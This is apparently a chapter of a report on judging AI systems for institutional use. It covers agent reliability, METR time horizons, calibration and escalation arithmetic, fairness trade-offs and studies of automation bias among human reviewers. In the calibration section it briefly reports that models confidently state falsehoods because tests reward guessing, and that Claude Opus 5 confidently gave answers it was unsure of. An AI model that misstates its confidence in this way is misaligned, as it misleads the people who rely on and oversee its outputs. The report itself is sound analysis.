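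The tracker's table supports a milder version of their conclusion. Its six most accurate agents are also its six most reliable. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Robustness, which makes up a third of the score, was already above 0.8 for every agent, so it had little room to rise. Reliability has therefore improved, but less than accuracy, and the evidence comes from two benchmarks with one agent setup for each. A hospital choosing a system would learn more from running its own cases five times than from the overall score.

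### Longer tasks and finished work

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends heavily on the required success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes from METR's report that the 80% horizon was only 25 minutes.

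That ratio of about five was typical of the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure. The ratio has since been larger for at least one model. In February 2026, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* found the divergence odd because the two time horizons had previously moved together. METR still describes the two trends as very similar and expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow them.

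By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Progress on this measure is very fast. The exact horizons are much less certain:

- After METR corrected a mistake in March, its 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports.
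- A new task suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).
- Taking account of people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changes the doubling time, as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found.
- For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30, so equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty, as Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed.

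The bank needs 98% success, not 80%. If the fitted curve for GPT-5 held at that level, the model would reach 98% only on tasks of about a minute. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives about half a minute, even though its 50% horizon was six times GPT-5's, so the curve is clearly unreliable at that level. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks to measure one, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

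METR's tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria that software can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares performance on them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a different index of capability, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the method alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

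METR has begun to test less tidy work in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, because of poor quality or departures from the project's conventions.

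*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) directly measures acceptance. For about 240 paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, people judged whether a client would accept an AI agent's result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. With this many projects, the sampling error for the top score is roughly six percentage points either way, which is too small to explain its lead over the other two.

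GPT-6 Astra handles week-long software tasks on METR's measure and produces acceptable work on about a fifth of freelance projects. These results are compatible because the freelance projects require different skills from the software tasks, and a client judges the whole product. A law firm or an architect's office should expect its acceptance rate to differ from both.

### How evidence goes out of date

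The best-known case of a test result that didn't carry over to new settings is a sepsis model from Epic, the American supplier of hospital record software. Hundreds of hospitals used the model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

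*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of stays. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had rebuilt the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use.

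*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original model did little better than chance once predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on their own suspicions were excluded. Part of its apparent skill came from data on the clinicians' orders. The same software would therefore perform differently at a hospital where staff ordered tests earlier or later, or began to wait for the alert.

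Populations can change within a single hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the arrival of COVID-19 patients caused too many false alerts, even though the model itself had not changed.

Suppliers change their models, sometimes without changing the name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. An update that improves a system on average can still make it worse at the task an institution uses it for. The institution's own staff can also make it worse by rewriting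 a prompt, since Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording alone made some agents less successful.

An institution can avoid some of this by fixing the version it uses and repeating its tests whenever the version, prompt or workflow changes, much as a bank revalidates a credit model. It can't keep its mix of cases from changing, so it also has to keep checking live cases. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, the bank would need to check about 400 contracts, which would take two months at 50 a week.

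Evidence against using a system also goes out of date. A company might have decided in October 2025 not to give freelance projects to AI agents because the best of them succeeded on 2.5%. A year later, the best success rate was about 16 times as high.

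## What does a system's stated confidence add?

An error rate describes a batch of outputs but doesn't show which ones are wrong, so the bank has had to treat all its contracts alike. If the system gave the probability that each output is right, the bank could review the doubtful ones and use the rest without review. That is safe only if the probabilities roughly match how often the outputs are right.

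*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. When a well-calibrated system gives answers at 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (80–90%, 90–100% and so on), finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps:

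ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |c_b − a_b|

Bin b contains n_b of the n answers, c_b is their average stated confidence, and a_b is the share that were right. The result depends partly on how many bins the evaluator chooses. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is a perfect score, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe.

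A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in deciding what to review. Suppose the bank has 1,000 difficult contracts and the system will get 6.35% of them wrong. If it states a confidence of 93.65% for every contract, its ECE is zero, but the bank learns only the error rate. Another system makes just as many errors but states a 0.5% chance of error for 700 contracts, 10% for 200 and 40% for 100. Because all three figures are correct, its ECE is also zero. The second system has a better Brier score (0.045 against 0.059) because that score also measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

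### When to pass a case to a person

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives when a classifier should decline to answer. If the harm from declining is a fraction t of the harm from an error, the classifier should answer when its probability of error is below t and otherwise pass the case on. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the harm from declining varies from case to case, so a bank could set a stricter threshold for large loans than for small ones.

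Passing an uncertain case to a person is a form of *escalation*. If the bank's earlier figures hold ($20 per review, 60% of errors caught, $5,000 per uncaught error) and reviewers make no false overrides, the threshold for review is still 0.67%, but the bank now applies it to each contract instead of to the whole batch.

| Stated chance of error | Contracts | Expected errors | Cost if unreviewed | Cost if reviewed |
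|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 700 | 3.5 | $17,500 | $21,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | $100,000 | $44,000 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | $200,000 | $82,000 |

Under Chow's rule, the bank reviews only the last 300 contracts, at a total cost of $143,500. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $147,000, and reviewing none would cost $317,500.

If the system is overconfident about the 700 contracts and gets 3% of them wrong instead of 0.5%, selective review costs $231,000 and full review costs $182,000. Selective review therefore costs the bank an extra $49,000 in this case, compared with a saving of $3,500 if the stated confidence is right. The bank should review selectively only if it puts the chance of such overconfidence below about one in 15.

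*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known, which they usually aren't, and cites work showing that the rule does poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. Checking the estimates takes a lot of testing. To show that the error rate among the confident outputs is below 0.67%, the bank would need to check about 450 contracts and find no errors. Even if the true rate were 0.5%, it would have only about a one in ten chance of finding none, so in practice it would have to check several thousand.

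How the bank handles contracts after escalation matters even more in this example. Of the $143,500, $120,000 comes from errors that reviewers miss in the 300 escalated contracts. Having a person do those contracts from scratch, at the earlier figure of $210 each, would cost the bank $63,000 instead of the current $126,000. The $63,000 estimate assumes that people get only 3% of contracts wrong, and they may do worse on the ones that are difficult for the system.

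### How accurate language models' confidence is

An institution can ask a language model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is just more generated text, because training teaches a model how people express confidence, not how often the model is right. This description fits small models well. Those with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). The probabilities a model computes for its next words separate right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence does, but suppliers of closed models often don't reveal them.

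Larger models do better, although the results vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The questions covered physical reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidence was either close to 25% or above 80%.

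Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, a good score doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence is informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.040. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, answered only 70.5% correctly but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% confidence every time would have given the volunteer 0.208, so varying it improved the score by 0.103. Although this was only one person, the volunteer's confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones on this test, perhaps because people who look something up can tell whether they found it.

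*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest ones. An institution that sends only low-confidence outputs to human review would therefore let errors on hard tasks through unreviewed, which is worse than reviewing some easy cases unnecessarily.

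All of the models in *ConfidenceBench* now have successors, some of which may be much better calibrated. But 200 questions are too few to show whether answers given with 99.5% confidence are correct 99.5% of the time or only 97%, and the bank's choice between selective and full review depended on a difference of that size.

### Whether training and tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models confidently state falsehoods partly because training and testing reward it. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the leading benchmarks score answers because they doubt that adding more tests for false statements would be enough.

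If a test instead deducts k points for a wrong answer, answering pays only when

confidence > k / (1 + k).

If a test deducts one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The bank accepts an unreviewed output only if it is at least 99.33% likely to be right, and a test would have to deduct 149 points to reward the same caution. A model tuned for an ordinary test, even one that penalises errors, will therefore answer many questions that the bank would want it to escalate.

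There is some direct evidence that the reward makes a difference. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by earning rewards for good answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Developers can evidently adjust how readily a model declines to answer, and the best setting will differ between uses such as banking and quizzes.

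*AA-Omniscience*, a prominent test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing. Each model gets 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business, and cannot search the web. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

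In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so by subtraction it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. When it doesn't give a correct answer, it therefore gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each give a wrong answer in 4% of such cases, the lowest share of any model.

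The model with the best net score may be the wrong choice for a supervised institution. Suppose that each wrong answer costs $5,000 and that each question a model declines costs $210, because a person has to answer it. At Fable 5.2's rates of wrong answers and declined questions, 100 questions would cost about $62,000. A hypothetical model that answered half the questions correctly, gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest, and declined the others would have a net score of 48 and cost about $20,000. A low share of wrong answers is not enough either, since a model could achieve it by declining nearly everything. On the older questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest share, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably could answer few of them correctly.

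Newer models don't always decline to answer more readily. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall in June 2026 but 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score hardly changed, but an institution that loses much more from an error than it gains from a correct answer would be worse off after the upgrade.

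In July, Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure of. In a looser sense, calibration also covers judgments with no answer key. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in biology research because it overrated minor variations on existing work. The newest models thus have far more knowledge than those of 2025, and some rarely give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. But none of these results gives an institution a confidence figure it can use without checking it on its own cases.

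### Guarantees from tested cases

An institution can use cases with known answers to correct a model's confidence. *Temperature scaling*, for example, rescales the model's internal scores by a single constant, which the institution chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on those cases. This can remove general overconfidence, but it can't do much for a model whose wrong answers receive the same confidence as its right ones.

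*Selective prediction* means using a system's answer only when its confidence is above a cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose the cut-off so that the error rate among accepted answers will be below a target with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The bank would try a cut-off on contracts with known answers, count the errors above it, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, as with the rule of three. It would then raise the cut-off until the bound was low enough, adjusting the bound for the number of cut-offs tried. The confidence figures don't need to be calibrated, because the guarantee is based on the errors the bank observed. If they discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers, the bank will be able to accept very few. The method assumes that the test contracts and future ones are independent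 draws from the same population.

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the bank wants the date on which a loan falls due, and the system assigns a probability to each date in the contract. The procedure for a 95% guarantee is as follows:

1. The bank takes 999 contracts with known due dates and gives each a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the correct date.
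2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as its cut-off.
3. For a new contract, it keeps every date whose score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the cut-off.

The correct date's score in the new contract is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of being in the first 950. The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the new contract could just as well have been one of the 999. The result therefore holds even if the system's probabilities are poor.

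If the bank uses the output when the set contains one date and escalates when it contains several, more than 5% of the dates it uses may be wrong, because the 95% guarantee applies to all contracts together. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new contracts get one date and the other 800 get several. About 50 sets may miss the correct date, and all 50 could be among the 200 that the bank doesn't escalate. A quarter of the dates it used would then be wrong, even though the guarantee held. A bank that cares about errors in the outputs it uses therefore needs selective prediction, or a conformal method designed to control those errors.

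A change in the cases or the model, such as a new type of loan or a software update, can break the assumption behind both guarantees. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* notes that even when a model's confidence is informative in familiar settings, it becomes less informative in new ones. The bank will not notice this by checking only the contracts it escalates, so it also has to check some of the others.

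### When confidence means different things for different groups

A system can be well calibrated on average but not for a particular group. Suppose a system states a 10% chance of error for each of 1,000 applicants. If it is wrong about 8% of the 900 in the majority and 28% of the 100 in a minority, it makes 100 errors in total, which matches the stated 10%, so it appears perfectly calibrated. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that institutions rarely check calibration even for a whole population, let alone within groups.

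Calibrating a system separately for each group would fix this but generally create another inequality. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American judges and parole officers use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its supplier replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

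Both claims can be true. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived a related result for systems that flag people as high risk:

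false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

where p is the base rate, v is the share of flags that are correct, and m is the share of true cases that the system misses. If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, their false alarm rates have to differ. A lender that flags applicants likely to default could face these figures:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
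| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would default, and flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of good payers flagged | 10% | 27% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a reliable payer in group B is almost three times as likely to be flagged. The lender could equalise these rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but then a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both, and two people with the same risk could get different decisions. More data may narrow the gap by improving the predictions. Until they are perfect, someone has to decide which inequality is worse, and the answer may depend on whether a flag leads to a refusal or only to a phone call.

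The same arithmetic applies to predicting the system's own errors. If a system makes more errors on one group, a calibrated escalation rule will generally send more of that group's correct outputs to a person as well. Sargeant and colleagues describe how this could happen in consumer credit. Lenders often have thinner or noisier records on people they historically excluded, so the system is less certain about them. These applicants wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, even if they are as creditworthy as applicants the system approves at once. The extra review doesn't necessarily help them. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. They also cite work showing that withholding uncertain predictions can widen differences in accuracy between groups.

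Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a rule could be unlawful in the UK. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A lender would have to show that escalation reduces wrong decisions and that less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the model, would not be enough. They think the lender would face less legal risk if it showed the officer every prediction and put a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. They are less sure that this would improve decisions, because an officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone the model had rated low risk.

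Escalation also assumes that the person can find something the system missed. A reviewer who doubts a contract term can read the clause, but a loan officer or judge who receives an uncertain prediction about default or reoffending has no document that would settle the question, because the event has not happened yet.

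## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Passing a case to a person helps only if that person can tell right outputs from wrong ones. The figures for the bank's reviewers, who caught 60% of errors and wrongly overrode 1% of correct outputs, were hypothetical. Researchers have measured how real reviewers perform, mostly by giving doctors AI outputs that the researchers know are wrong. The results depend heavily on the kind of error and on how well the reviewer could do the task alone.

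### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of correct outputs that a reviewer accepts and the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects (the detection rate). Either rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

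The accuracy of the final decisions can't replace these rates because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, a change in procedure may raise accuracy merely by making people accept more of the system's answers. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 70% of its answers at random. The final answers are right in 70% × 70% + 30% × 30% = 58% of cases. If a training course leads her to accept 90%, still at random, accuracy rises to 66%. She is no better at spotting errors, and accuracy is still below the 70% the system would achieve without her.

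A reviewer who accepts a correct output may have reached the same answer on her own, in which case she did not rely on the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stricter pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. People answer before and after seeing the AI's advice.

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right.
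- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

A crossover experiment, in which the same people work with and without AI, lets us estimate all four rates. Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check 200 MRI scans for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Each clinician read the scans once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. AI help raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. We can divide the published results by whether the AI was right.

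| | AI right (90.9% of readings) | AI wrong (9.1% of readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician correct without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinician correct with AI | 99% | 67% |

The clinicians rejected 67% of the wrong diagnoses and accepted more than 99% of the correct ones, both slightly better than the rates for the bank's hypothetical staff. They switched to the AI's answer in about 97% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong (relative AI reliance), but kept their own answer in about 76% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance).

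The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI help (132 of 290) to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. But the AI misled clinicians in only 1.7% of readings and corrected them in 10.4%. The researchers counted every correct answer that became wrong when the AI was wrong, so the 132 cases probably include some in which clinicians would have changed their minds anyway, as people sometimes do when they read a difficult scan twice. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians went from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them, so their own accounts were a poor guide to their behaviour.

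### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. They believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

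| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison doesn't include radiologists working without AI, so some of the gap between right and wrong suggestions may come from the right ones helping rather than the wrong ones misleading. A wrong but neighbouring BI-RADS category is probably also easier to accept than a wrong diagnosis of a torn ligament. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so in clinical practice.

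Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found a similar effect with real software. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI system, which raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Overall, the false alarms made the radiologists more suspicious of an aneurysm, and they also led the inexperienced ones to recommend more intensive follow-up. The study had too few readers to show precisely how much experience helps.

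People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. An institution that replaces an AI system's draft with a junior colleague's would therefore still need to worry about whether the reviewer defers to it.

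Fluent advice from a language model can also mislead physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases, with the option of consulting a language model's advice. One group got sound advice throughout, and the other got advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. According to Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, the first group scored 84.9% and the second about 14 percentage points less. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The difference between the groups is the effect of the errors, since both had AI advice, though Patel treats it as the effect of using AI.

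### What the output leaves out

In Reynolds's hypothetical example, reviewers of a legal research tool catch nearly every fabricated citation but miss the omitted cases, because nothing in a draft shows what is missing from it. Similarly, a reviewer may have to reread the whole patient record to notice that a clinical summary leaves out a drug allergy.

*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes *commission errors*, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from *omission errors*, in which they fail to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. Screening studies suggest that omission errors can be serious even among specialists. In an eye-tracking study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without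 AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, apparently because the absence of a prompt reassured them.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found a similar trade-off using mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, the readers missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it. They also correctly cleared more of the healthy women. Far fewer women have cancer in real screening, so a clinic can't use these numbers to judge whether AI would help overall. In the much larger MASAI trial, readers found more cancers with AI support, but the AI could still have caused them to miss some, as long as it helped them find more.

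In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), primary-care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 participants missed each error, epocrates reports. The radiologists had to interpret a difficult image, whereas these physicians had to read a plausible message closely enough to find what was wrong with it.

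Omissions cost more to find than errors in the extracted terms. A reviewer can check the extracted terms for $20, but finding missing terms means rereading the contract, which costs $60. Suppose half of the bank's 2% of errors are omissions. At $5,000 each, they cost an average of $50 per contract, so the extra $40 is worth spending only if rereading catches more than 80% of them. A bank can't tell whether it does if it knows only that its reviewers catch 60% of all errors.

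### Is the pair better than the better of the two?

In the MRI experiment, clinicians with AI were right in 96.4% of readings, compared with 90.9% for the AI alone and 87.2% for the clinicians alone. This result is far from typical. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call it *complementarity*, meaning that the pair makes fewer errors than either would alone.

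*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), so AI help usually improved people's work. But the combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

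The results behind this average differed greatly between tasks. Combining humans and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, but a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, whereas people who are bad at it override the AI when they shouldn't.

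Decision tasks showed losses on average. Creative tasks, such as producing text or images, did significantly better, but they made up only about a tenth of the comparisons, and their average gain was not clearly different from zero. Creative work may let people divide the labour, with the AI writing a draft and a person improving it, while in a decision task the person usually has to choose between two answers.

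Later research mostly fits this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. The median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that a later randomised trial found GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and that gains may be larger when physicians get training or when the AI is built into their workflow. But these gains are relative to physicians working without AI, which is a lower standard than outperforming the AI alone.

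If current models outperform people on more tasks than the models of 2020 to 2023 did, more tasks will fall into the category where human review of decisions tended to reduce accuracy. That doesn't by itself justify removing the reviewers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity compares only average accuracy. A human-AI pair can achieve it while both members are poor at the task, or while the pair's decisions get worse for one group of people. It also leaves out the time the interaction takes. The meta-analysis weights all errors within a comparison equally, but an institution may accept a few extra minor errors if reviewers catch the disastrous ones.

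### Can a requirement for review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee automated decisions. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial systems, because adding a human reviewer appears to solve problems that it leaves in place. Officials and suppliers can then point to the reviewer instead of defending the system.

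Whether a review requirement does harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose an agency's staff get 3% of cases wrong, an AI system gets 10% wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the system's errors without adding any, so 4% of reviewed cases are still wrong. If the agency would have used the system unreviewed, the requirement cuts errors from 10% to 4%. If the agency would have kept relying on its staff but adopts the system because review makes it seem safe, errors rise from 3% to 4%. Experiments support Green's claim that reviewers often miss AI errors, but they can't show how often agencies adopt a system because review makes it seem safe, as Green also argues.

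Defenders of human review reply that the failures come from bad working conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) sets out four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An effective overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly. *Beyond Automation* (2026) adds time and independence, and applies the point to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

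Faas and colleagues also show how easily an institution can fail to provide these conditions. In their workshops, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check the points an AI system had given to 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A university that gave its reviewers this little time could still truthfully say that an expert had overseen the grading.

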